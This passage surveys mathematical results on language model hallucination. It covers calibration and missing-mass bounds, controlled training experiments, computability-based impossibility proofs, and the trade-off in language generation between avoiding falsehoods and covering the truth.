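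Kalai and Vempala also describe a program that nearly meets the bound, so no proof could raise it much for calibrated models in general. In the example above, the program memorises the training facts and states a random one 80% of the time, and otherwise picks an unseen factoid at random. At most 20% of its output is hallucinated, and there is a 99% chance that its miscalibration is below 0.8%. Kalai and Vempala concede that the program is neither efficient nor a good language model.

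### Where the bound gives no reason to expect errors

The theorem does not explain most invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Few references therefore appear only once in the training data, so calibration alone should cause few invented ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a limited capacity to store facts, which later proofs examine.

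They also prove a version of the bound that applies to each type of fact separately. In a hypothetical case where half of the training posts about people's lunches state facts that appear nowhere else, a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it generates. There might be no statistical reason for the same model to make mistakes about books.

The theorem also does not apply to facts that follow from a rule. A model can correctly write that 17 is less than 124,398 without having seen that comparison. Some facts are partly systematic. If a person eats the same lunch at the same place every day, a model can learn the pattern and predict the next lunch. Kalai and Vempala accept that such patterns can violate their regularity assumption and might make models hallucinate less. They also allow that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower for real documents, which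 contain several related facts.

The 2024 theorem covers only generation without a prompt, but prompts can raise or lower the error rate. A prompt that already contains the relevant facts may leave the model nothing to invent. A prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" cannot be truthfully completed with a list of names. Kalai and colleagues later extended the Good-Turing analysis to allow for abstentions, as part of a proof that links generation to classification.

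Even for base models, the theorem depends on calibration, not just good prediction. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that outputs "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise generates text as before. Its hallucination rate is below 1%, but its training loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. They leave open whether accurate prediction alone can force a model to hallucinate at some minimum rate. They do not call hallucination inevitable, because post-training can make a model uncalibrated.

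### Experiments with deliberate miscalibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships on models whose training data they controlled. The simplest were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, so they can join the beginning of one film's record to the end of another's. They trained each model on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated.

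The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the monofact rate, from about 0% to about 50%, but only half as fast. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration rose too. At a monofact rate of 100%, the sampling term for 10,000 documents is about 6%, so if the theorem's assumptions hold, a hallucination rate of 50% implies miscalibration of at least 44%. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly.

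They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose by counting 312 of the 5,000 training records, or about 6%, one extra time. The monofact rate of the original data stayed the same, but in some cases the hallucination rate halved. The effect was largest when the monofact rate was high. It disappeared as they extended the extra count to the whole dataset, because repeating everything equally leaves the proportions unchanged.

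Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four transformers, all small by current standards, on 10,000 invented biographies. In free generation, a biography with false details counted as a hallucination. They tested recall by having the models complete sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is". At a monofact rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced T5-Small's hallucination rate by about 40%. Its recall accuracy stayed at roughly the level it had reached before the repeats, but would have kept improving without them.

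The results were weaker for the two GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of current chatbots. Late repetition made them hallucinate more. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages had almost no effect on any of the four models. These results are all compatible with the theorem. Miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate, but the actual rate falls only if the model moves probability from false claims to true ones.

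Miao and Kearns think repetition makes a model more confident in a subset of facts, so it draws less often on the uncertain ones. They warn that the model may then bring up the repeated facts too often. They also question the standard practice of removing duplicates from training data, though removing them helps models generalise to new cases. The experiments did not test whether repetition harms reasoning.

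### Every new claim as a risk

The 2024 bound can be uninformative for a badly miscalibrated model, even one that hallucinates often. If the missing mass is 20% but 60% of a model's output consists of claims absent from its training data, its miscalibration is about 40% and the bound is below zero. Yet if the model cannot distinguish true unseen claims from false ones, most of that 60% must be false.

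Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a bound that covers this case. They define the innovation rate as the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data. Let K be the greatest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K ÷ (δU))

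In the proof, each unseen statement has at most a K/U chance of being true, so on average at most that fraction of the model's new output is true. If there are a million facts and 10¹² unseen statements, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the new output is false. The model in the example would hallucinate at least 59.99% of the time, however poor its calibration.

Since the training data contains only truths, every hallucination must be something new. Das and Srivastava therefore call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination. Under their assumptions, a model must innovate to hallucinate, and if it innovates, it almost certainly hallucinates at some rate above zero. In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, calibration leads to hallucination because a calibrated model must innovate whenever there is any missing mass.

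Das and Srivastava also reduce the chance that their guarantee fails from 1% to K/U, which is one in a million in the example. A model can spread its new output over many statements, most of which must be false, or concentrate it on a few, which will almost certainly be false. But with this lower chance of failure, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is only the innovation rate divided by K + 1, or about 0.00006% for the model with an innovation rate of 60%.

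Das and Srivastava stress that their bounds do not weaken as the training set grows. Kalai and Vempala's bound does weaken, unless one assumes that all unseen factoids have the same expected frequency as well as the same chance of being true. Without the frequency assumption, the term for the ratio of facts to falsehoods is n times larger, rising from 0.0003 to 300 in the earlier example, which leaves no bound at all. Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. More data could still reduce how often the model innovates. When they restate their result in terms of missing mass, they have to divide by K + 1 again, so a missing mass of 20% guarantees a hallucination rate of only about 0.00002%, even before miscalibration is subtracted.

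Their experiments are small. When they repeated a version of Miao and Kearns's test with biographical records, the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were identical, as they say one might have expected. Models that chose each item based on the previous three or more items rarely produced a record that was not in the training data, because the longer context let them repeat records they had seen.

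Another test used similar models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges counted an output as a hallucination if it could not be a review. The two rates again rose and fell together, but this test measured whether the text made sense as a review, not whether it was true.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is doubtful for ordinary chatbots. If a model has learned that Ada was born in Paris and Ben in London, it can correctly say that they were born in different cities, even if no document says so. Kalai and Vempala leave such systematic statements out of their set of factoids. Das and Srivastava suggest that the set could contain every string a model can produce, which makes the assumption much harder to accept. They recognise that feedback on truth might reduce hallucination while a model continues to innovate. In their framework, retrieval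 enlarges the set of statements the system has seen, but the system can still make statements outside that set.

### When some unseen claims are true

Scientific discovery also requires claims that are not in the training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions almost rule out discovery, because under them a model has only a tiny chance of finding an unseen truth. The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen claims that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. Each of these has a probability between α and β of being true, and almost all other unseen claims are false.

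If a model draws candidates from the frontier, its expected ratio of discoveries to false candidates lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). On average, it makes one false claim per discovery when each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, and nine when each has a 10% chance. A model can improve the ratio by choosing candidates that are more likely to be true, but these tend to be smaller advances.

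Uzunoglu and colleagues then use the monofact rate to bound discovery from both sides. Let m be the monofact rate, c the miscalibration and ρ the share of unseen output that falls outside the frontier. Leaving out the small terms,

α(1 − ρ)(m − c) ≤ expected discovery rate ≤ β(m + c)

For example, if m is 20%, c is zero, α is 10%, β is 50% and half the unseen output falls outside the frontier, discoveries make up between 1% and 10% of the output. The upper limit also requires that the model never gives a frontier candidate the same probability as a training fact. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so their experiments test the direction of the effect and not these numbers.

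Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, were trained to propose chemical formulas from a list of elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. A "monofact" here was a set of elements that occurred in only one training example, which is a looser definition than a single fact seen once.

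For gpt-oss-20b, with 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 21.3% with no monofacts to 22.5% at a monofact rate of 50% and 27.8% at 100%. The trend also appeared when the number of different element sets was held constant, and in a separate task about editing DNA sequences. It disappeared when the model was trained on the same examples three or five times, which made its confidence calibration worse at high monofact rates.

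A wrong formula offered as a candidate is not a hallucination unless the model presents it as the answer, but Uzunoglu and colleagues count every unseen wrong formula as one. On unseen materials from the same 2024 copy as the training data, both discoveries and these errors increased with the monofact rate, as their theory predicts. On the newer materials, 98–99% of the output was unseen at every monofact rate, so the unseen share could hardly increase. Instead, a higher monofact rate replaced some wrong formulas with correct ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the kinds of materials in the database, which their theorem doesn't necessarily cover.

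## The proofs from computability (2024)

In January 2024, Xu and colleagues posted a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination. It is broader than the bound Kalai and Vempala had posted two months earlier, because it applies to models whether or not they are calibrated, and it covers questions whose answers follow from rules as well as arbitrary facts. The proof uses computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory.

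### A world with one right answer to every question

Xu and colleagues replace the real world with a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input text. For the input "Is shark a fish or mammal?", the correct output might be "Fish." The function must be computable, meaning that some program can work out its output for any input in finite time. The model trains on more and more inputs paired with their correct outputs, passing through a series of stages: untrained, trained on one pair, trained on two, and so on.

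Under their definition, a model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f's on at least one input. The term therefore applies to a model over its whole training, not to a particular statement. One wrong output among infinitely many is enough if it happens at every stage, but a model that makes a million mistakes early in training and later reaches a stage with none does not hallucinate. The question is whether one training method can reach an error-free stage for every possible f.

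### The diagonal construction

The proof that hallucination cannot be eliminated uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. You list the models and the inputs, then choose the correct outputs so that every model gets at least one wrong. Suppose that three models answer three questions with numbers. You define the correct answer to question 1 as Model A's answer plus one, the correct answer to question 2 as Model B's answer plus one, and the correct answer to question 3 as Model C's answer plus one.

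| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 2 | **6** |
| Correct answer (f) | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Each model's bolded answer is wrong. Model C happens to be right on question 1 but is wrong on question 3.

The same method works for an infinite list that includes every model at every stage of training. Xu and colleagues order the list so that each entry has trained only on questions that come before its own. They can then fix the correct answers one at a time, which avoids circularity even though the models train on outputs of f and f depends on the models. The theorem covers any collection of models that a program can list. All existing models belong to such a collection, according to the paper, because they run in polynomial time.

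One error per model might not matter, so Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which each correct answer must differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Adding one to the largest of those answers ensures this. Question 1 involves only Model A, so the correct answer is still 5. On question 2, Models A and B answer 7 and 2, so the correct answer becomes 8. On question 3, the three models answer 1, 9 and 6, so it becomes 10. Model A is now wrong on every question, Model B from question 2 onwards and Model C from question 3 onwards. If the questions never end, every model is wrong infinitely often.

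The list can also consist of one model at all its stages, so for every model there is some f on which it hallucinates. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its work, since a model with a checking step is also a model.

They also give an example in which f is a ranking, such as a chart of songs. The model is given every comparison among some of the items and asked which of two new items ranks higher. The proof defines the ranking to contradict whatever the model answers. The earlier comparisons don't settle the matter, so the honest answer is "unknown", which the theorem counts as an error. In a related experiment, Xu and colleagues accepted "unknown" when an item was new, provided the model gave this answer every time, but all five models failed. Some answered "unknown" to one comparison and "true" to its reverse.

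### Gödel and the halting problem

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) relies on two older results. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some true statements unprovable. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

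The argument based on Gödel concerns a model that states that its own training data leaves out some true facts. If the statement is false, the model has stated a falsehood. If it is true, nothing in the training data can verify it, and Banerjee and colleagues count unverifiable output as hallucination. But the statement is plainly true of any finite dataset, and a true statement is not a hallucination in the usual sense. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove but does not force it to assert anything false.

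The halting argument starts from the fact that an idealised transformer can simulate any computer program, so no program can predict, for every model and prompt, whether the output will ever end. Banerjee and colleagues infer that a model cannot predict what it will write, and so could write anything, including falsehoods. This does not follow, because many individual programs are easy to predict even though no method can predict them all. One example is a program that always outputs "I don't know". A system can also check a draft after writing it. If developers limit the length of the output, running the model up to that limit shows whether the output ends.

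Banerjee and colleagues argue that finding a particular fact in a body of data is undecidable too, but in their proof the data can grow without limit. In their proof about fact-checking, any difference in wording from an ideal model's output counts as a hallucination, even if the answer is correct.

Undecidability has little bearing on ordinary factual questions, because an undecidable problem always consists of infinitely many questions. For any finite set of questions, a program can give all the right answers by looking them up in a table. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but a table with one entry could have supplied the correct date.

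Computability does matter for questions about arbitrary programs. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, prove that any model that must answer "halts" or "doesn't halt" will fail on infinitely many programs. If it failed on only finitely many, you could store the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest, which would solve the halting problem. But as with tasks that take too long, a model could run each program for a limited time and abstain if it is still running.

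Other questions have no yes-or-no answer. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. An acceptable answer is that the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove it. Banerjee and colleagues demonstrate their argument with a prompt that asks for a five-word sentence, preceded by a note that five words are left, preceded by a note that ten are left, and so on without end. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed to produce the correct text, which would have no beginning. Here too, a model could truthfully reply that the task is impossible.

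### Some world, but not necessarily ours

Xu and colleagues prove that for every model there is some world in which it fails. This doesn't mean that every model fails in our world, just as a student who would fail some exam won't necessarily fail next week's. They argue that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world" because their formal world is part of the real one, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

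The theorem about lists is stronger because a single f makes every model on the list err. But that f is computable, so some program outside the list reproduces it. In the table above, a fourth model that answered 5, 3 and 7 would make no errors. Suzuki and colleagues prove that there is one set of correct answers on which every computable model errs. No program can compute those answers, because that program would be a model that never errs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the diagonal argument and concludes that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible", though it acknowledges that the proof assumes a truth outside the set of models.

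In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu compares the construction to a tester who keeps changing the answer. The tester asks for 1 + 1, rejects 2 and insists on 3. After retraining, the model answers 3, and the tester insists on 4. When the model finally says it doesn't know, the tester rejects that too. Bowen Xu does not consider such errors hallucinations.

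An appendix by Xu and colleagues shows that the impossibility result depends on the range of possible worlds, each represented by a function. If a program can list these functions, one model can learn any of them without error from a finite number of examples. The classic method, from Mark Gold's work in 1967, is to use the first function on the list that fits every example so far. Each wrong function ahead of the true one eventually conflicts with an example and is dropped, while the true one never is. This method is far too slow for practical use, and there is no way to tell when the model has reached the true function. Still, it would work if the truth were any function that a program can compute in polynomial time. The impossibility arises only when the truth could be any computable function.

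### When "I don't know" counts as an error

Because each input has only one correct output, "I don't know" is wrong whenever the correct output is something else, so a program that always abstains hallucinates under the formal definition. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues accept that such a program never hallucinates in the ordinary sense, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They then make the weaker claim that a model which answers some questions outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world.

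Shi and colleagues allow many correct outputs, but their version of the diagonal proof treats abstention even more strangely. For each model, they choose one question and define every output as correct except the model's most likely one. If that output is "I don't know", any other reply counts as correct, however absurd. The proof also guarantees only a tiny chance of error on that question, one in a million if there are a million possible outputs.

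Suzuki and colleagues also give each input a set of acceptable outputs, which can include different wordings and "I don't know". But their diagonal theorem requires a world in which "I don't know" is unacceptable for infinitely many inputs.

### Infinitely many errors at a negligible rate

A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still almost never be wrong in use. Number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that input i makes up a share 2⁻ⁱ of all prompts, so that half the prompts are input 1 and a quarter are input 2. If a model is right on the first 30 inputs and wrong on all the others, its error rate is

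2⁻³¹ + 2⁻³² + 2⁻³³ + … = 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.00000000093

which is below one in a billion. A model that is wrong only on input 1 makes just one error, but its error rate is 50%.

The diagonal proof works for any ordering of the list of models, so it does not show which inputs a real model would get wrong. If a model comes first, the stronger version of the proof makes it wrong on every input. But if models and inputs are both ordered from shortest to longest, a model whose shortest program is a gigabyte long comes so late that its guaranteed errors begin only with inputs of about a gigabyte. The error rate on questions people actually ask has to be measured.

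Suzuki and colleagues go further and prove that training can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, even though the diagonal theorem still holds. Their result requires four conditions:

- Every input has at least one acceptable output.
- The training inputs are independent random draws from the same distribution as the inputs that the model will receive in use.
- Every output in the training data is acceptable, and its distribution depends only on its input.
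- There are enough training examples.

Suzuki and colleagues make no assumptions about grammar or meaning and don't require the truth to be computable. The number of training examples needed depends on the distribution of inputs, so it generally can't be known in advance unless one knows a minimum share of inputs that are shorter than each length. They add that some training outputs could be wrong, as long as the most frequent output for each input is acceptable.

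The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores the training examples in a table. It returns the stored output for any input it has seen and an empty text for any other. Its error rate can't exceed the probability that the next input is missing from the table, which is the missing mass from Kalai and Vempala's argument, applied to prompts. This probability falls towards zero as the table grows, if the distribution doesn't change. If the program returned "I don't know" instead of an empty text, it would never state a falsehood, and more data would only increase the share of inputs it could answer.

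The amount of data required can be enormous. If 99.5% of inputs have at most 20 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, the proof's formula requires about 1.7 × 10³⁴ examples to guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues stress that real models may need far fewer, because natural language has patterns that their theorem does not take into account. They also prove that, without assumptions about such patterns or input length, for any training method and any fixed number of examples, there is some world and some mix of inputs in which the expected error rate is at least 50%. Unlike the diagonal theorem, this result gives an error rate, but it also concerns a worst-case world.

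They conclude that when hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not a limit from computability theory. That is a fair reply to the diagonal argument, but it doesn't make hallucination easy to remove, because arbitrary facts have few patterns for a model to learn and more text may not lower the monofact rate.

### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu accepts that hallucinations can become rare in a "closed world", where the questions in use resemble those in training. In an "open world", the range of tasks has no limit and the future may differ from the past, so later inputs need not come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Bertrand Russell's turkey illustrates the difficulty. It is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the day the farmer kills it.

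Bowen Xu distinguishes two types of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts a fact in its training data, and further training can in principle correct this. In false generalisation, a model extends past experience to a new case and gets it wrong, which Xu considers inevitable. Xu treats outdated knowledge, such as naming a former capital of China as the current one, as a separate kind of error.

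The argument supports the claim that no model can be guaranteed to be right about every new case. It does not show that every model must state falsehoods at some positive rate, because a model could abstain on new cases. Bowen Xu replies that nobody wants a system that only repeats what it has memorised. If it learns that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, it should be able to work out 1 × 2. But that answer follows logically from what the system has learned, so giving it does not risk a false generalisation. The harder cases are those where the evidence supports an answer without proving it. Xu also points out that a second model trained to detect errors does not remove the difficulty, because it too has to generalise to new cases.

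### Outside sources as an escape

Xu and colleagues exempt models with outside help from their theorem. Shi and colleagues study this exempt case by modelling retrieval as an oracle, an idealised source that a program can consult. They prove that for some f, every ordinary model makes errors but a model with the oracle can avoid them. Their proof defines the correct answer as whatever the oracle returns, so a model that copies the oracle cannot be wrong. Real retrieval has no such guarantee, because documents can be out of date, incomplete or false.

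The escape also works only for that f. If you list all the models that can consult the same oracle, the diagonal construction produces a new f that none of them computes correctly. Banerjee and colleagues similarly point out that a program with an oracle may be able to decide whether ordinary programs halt, but not whether all programs with the same oracle do.

Shi and colleagues tested retrieval with the open model Mistral-7B and invented scientific facts, such as that "Aurorium" is a room-temperature superconductor. Over 1,000 queries, the model with retrieval was about 98.6% accurate. When they introduced 15% noise into the data, it scored 76.5% on their measure of robustness. A hybrid system that also trained the model on frequently requested facts was about 96.5% accurate and scored 92.3% on robustness with the same noise. They recommend "principled abstention" for questions a system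 can't reliably handle, meaning that it states its limits or asks for a verified source.

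## The trade-off between avoiding falsehoods and covering the truth (2024 to 2026)

A program that only repeats one true sentence never states a falsehood, but it leaves out nearly all of the truth. Since 2024, several theorists have asked how much of the truth a model can cover without producing falsehoods. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) set up the problem as a game between a generator and an opponent.

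### A game with valid examples only

A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements about some subject. The opponent secretly chooses one language from a list that the generator knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a string that the opponent has not yet revealed. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid, meaning that they belong to the chosen language. It can check whether a string belongs to any particular language on the list, but it is never told which of its outputs were valid.

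The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning you can number its languages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm wins for every such list. This was surprising because Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had studied the harder task of identifying the language and found it impossible for most lists.

Suppose, using numbers in place of strings, that every language on the list is a sequence of evenly spaced numbers. Some sequences have a starting point, while others run forever in both directions. If the opponent reveals 5 and 8, the language must also contain 11, 14, 17 and so on, so the generator can safely output those. But it can never determine where the sequence starts, or whether it has a start at all, because the opponent may not have revealed the lower numbers yet.

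Gold's method of choosing the first candidate language that fits every example can get stuck here on a language that is too large. If the true language is the even numbers and the generator's current guess is all whole numbers, every example fits the guess, so the generator never corrects it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore favors smaller languages. At step t, it takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that lack a revealed string. A remaining language is "critical" if it lies inside every remaining language ahead of it, and the algorithm outputs a string from the last critical language. The true language eventually becomes critical, because every earlier language that lacks one of its strings gets discarded. From then on, any critical language further down the list lies inside the true one, so all its strings are valid.

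The generator never detects that it has reached this point. It may also keep moving to ever smaller languages, so that its outputs come from a narrow part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination and its later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model keeps producing only a few kinds of output. They left open whether the narrowing was necessary.

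### Missing or merely late

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) treat the strings in a language as true statements and all other strings as hallucinations. A generator has "breadth" if it can eventually produce every true statement it has not been shown. They prove that a generator with breadth must hallucinate if no algorithm can identify the languages on a list, which is the case for many lists.

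One example is a list that contains the language of all whole numbers from 1 upwards and, for each number i, the language of all of these numbers except i. The opponent reveals 1 to 6, then 8, 9, 10 and so on. The language may not contain 7, or the opponent could still reveal it later.

| | 7 is missing | 7 is late |
|---|---|---|
| The generator can output 7 | It can state a falsehood | It covers the truth |
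| The generator rules out 7 | It makes no mistake | It leaves out a truth |

The opponent can exploit this by holding back 7 until the generator rules it out. If the generator never does, the true language is all whole numbers except 7, and the generator never loses the ability to state a falsehood. If it does, the opponent reveals 7 and holds back the next unrevealed number instead. If the generator rules out each number held back, the opponent eventually reveals every number, so the true language is all whole numbers and the generator has wrongly ruled out a truth infinitely often.

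Avoiding falsehoods alone is easy in this example, because the generator can always output one more than the largest number revealed so far. Once the opponent has revealed anything larger than the missing number, every output is valid. But the generator never goes back to output valid smaller numbers that the opponent skipped.

The original proof covers any generator for which a program can decide whether a string is a possible output. This includes all models that write one token at a time, even if they use tools such as a code interpreter. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later constructed a list on which no generator of any kind succeeds.

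Kalavasis and colleagues prove that generators also fail when the examples are independent random draws instead of arriving in a hostile order, because some truths may be very rare. If 7 made up 1% of the draws, 1,000 draws would miss it only about 0.004% of the time, so its absence would be strong evidence that it isn't one of the truths. If it made up one draw in a million, 1,000 draws would miss it 99.9% of the time. When the frequency 7 would have is unknown, its absence could mean either that it is untrue or that it is rare. The unseen facts in Kalai and Vempala's calibration bound pose the same problem.

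### How much truth has to go

Kalavasis and colleagues count a generator as hallucinating if it gives any false statement a probability above zero. This strict definition makes the conflict less serious than it sounds. Suppose that at step t the generator gives a total probability of 1/t to the unrevealed numbers below the largest revealed one, and the rest to larger numbers. It can then produce every unrevealed number, so it has breadth. If 7 is missing from the true set, the chance that the generator outputs 7 is at most one in 1,000 after 1,000 steps, and keeps falling towards zero.

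The same method works for every countable list. With probability 1/t, a generator can pick an unrevealed string at random from all possible strings, and otherwise follow Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm. It still counts as hallucinating under the theorem, but its error rate has no positive floor. Its breadth has little value, because it rarely states the additional truths and mixes them with falsehoods when it does.

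Kalavasis and colleagues also studied a weaker form of breadth, in which the generator may leave out any finite number of truths. Their class of generators still cannot achieve this if the range of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. In the example, a generator that outputs only numbers above the largest revealed so far leaves out finitely many truths at any time, but its range keeps changing. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how much of the truth a generator must miss for a given rate of hallucination.

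Another measure of breadth is the share of the true language that the generator outputs over the whole game, counting strings in a fixed order. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports a result by Kleinberg and Fan Wei that for every countable list of languages, some algorithm outputs at least half of the true language while making only finitely many mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the opponent can reveal the other strings first and the generator is not allowed to repeat them.

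Panigrahi and colleagues then allow the generator to make mistakes forever and limit only how often it makes them. In July 2026, they proved that collections of languages form a hierarchy according to the hallucination rate they require. For any rate above zero, such as 30%, there is a collection for which a generator can guarantee a long-run error rate of 30% but no lower. For another collection, an opponent can prevent the generator from ever producing a valid string.

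Accepting more hallucinations doesn't always increase breadth. For any hallucination rate above zero and any share of the truth up to one half, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which a generator must hallucinate at least at that rate and can cover at most that share, even if it may hallucinate more. Repetition can also hide falsehoods, since a generator that outputs the same true sentence 99 times and a false one once has an error rate of 1% even though half of its distinct statements are false. Panigrahi and colleagues show that the hierarchy persists when generators may not repeat themselves.

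These floors exist only for uncountable collections, which are too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. If every language in a collection has a finite description, such as a grammar or a computer program, the collection is countable, and a generator can stop making mistakes after some finite time.

Arbitrary facts can still produce an uncountable collection. One example is the set of all possible combinations of birthdays in a world with infinitely many people. Most of these combinations have no finite description. The game requires a generator to state a new person's birthday at every step, without abstaining, so if the birthdays are random, it will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

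### What labelled false examples change

The difficulty with 7 is that the opponent reveals only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the generator also sees false strings, labelled as false, it can achieve breadth without hallucination for every countable list. In the example, it can treat every number as valid until that number is labelled false, so it eventually drops 7 if 7 is missing from the language and correctly keeps it if 7 is only late to appear. For other lists, Gold's method works again because a language that is too large now conflicts with one of the false examples.

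Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, in which people can mark a model's wrong answers. The support is weak for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Telling a model that Ada was not born on 3 May leaves 364 possible dates and gives no information about Ben's birthday. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the model eventually receives a label for every possible string, which no developer could provide. Feedback should help more when false statements share a pattern that the model can learn to recognise.

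### Whether a program can detect hallucinations

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study whether falsehoods can be detected automatically, rather than prevented. Their detector receives true strings one at a time and can check whether a model is able to output any particular string. At each step, it must output whether the model hallucinates, and from some point on its answer must always be right. They prove that such a detector exists for a list of languages exactly when some algorithm can identify the languages on the list.

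One half of the proof uses a detector to identify the true language by testing each candidate as if it were a model's output. The revealed examples rule out candidates that lack a true string, and the detector rules out those that contain a false one, so the first candidate to pass both tests is the true language. Since identification is impossible for most lists of candidates, detection is too.

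Labelled false examples also solve this problem. The detector checks whether the model can output any of the strings labelled false so far. It never flags a truthful model, and it eventually flags any model that can state a falsehood, because that falsehood eventually appears among the labelled examples. But however long the detector has run without flagging a model, the next example could still be a falsehood that the model can output.

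Karbasi and colleagues argue that their negative result applies even more strongly in practice, because their setting has no prompts, no errors in the training data and no limits on computation. But their detector has to decide whether a model could ever output a falsehood, which is harder than judging one answer at a time, as practical detectors usually do.

For any single fixed statement, a very simple rule is eventually right in their setting. The detector labels the statement false until it appears among the true examples. A true statement will eventually appear there, and a false one is labeled correctly from the start. The rule has little practical use because it rejects every truth that has not yet appeared in the examples. But it shows that the impossibility comes from requiring a verdict on infinitely many statements together. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying the easier task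 of detecting whether the share of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

### From endless games to ordinary questions

Real models have finite training data and answer questions of limited length, so the impossibility results don't apply to them directly. If the list of possible languages is finite, an algorithm can always identify the true one eventually, so the conflict between breadth and validity disappears in the limit. In a version of the whole-number example that stops at 1,000, the generator could wait until the opponent had revealed everything.

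But users won't wait, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that even a list of two languages can leave a learner uncertain for as long as the opponent likes. One of their languages contains all strings, and the other contains only strings of even length. If the opponent keeps revealing strings of even length, the learner can't tell whether strings of odd length are outside the language or just haven't appeared yet. A real model is in this position when its training ends, because it has seen a finite number of examples and some of the statements absent from them are true.

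How often this leads to errors depends on what share of people's questions concern such facts, and theorems about the limit don't quantify that share. The missing mass is a better guide, because it applies to a given amount of training data.

Prompts also matter, because a model can answer a question about the capital of France without being able to state every truth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their game to prompts by having the opponent choose the beginning of a string, which the generator must complete. In ordinary use, a model can also abstain, so ruling out 7 corresponds to saying "I don't know" when asked about it. The trade-off between breadth and validity then becomes a trade-off between coverage and error rate.

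### Choosing a model from true examples

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) consider a learner that sees a fixed number of true statements and must then choose between two ready-made models, one that never hallucinates and one that always does. They prove that for any method of choosing, there is a world in which the learner picks the wrong model with probability greater than one third.

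The construction treats statements as points on a line. One model produces only points from the left half, and the other produces only points from the right half. In one possible world, every point on the left is true, but only a finite set of points on the right is true. In the other world, the two sides are swapped. In both worlds, half the training examples come from each side. If the finite set contains many more than 2n² points, the sample will usually have no repeats, and a sample without repeats looks the same in both worlds.

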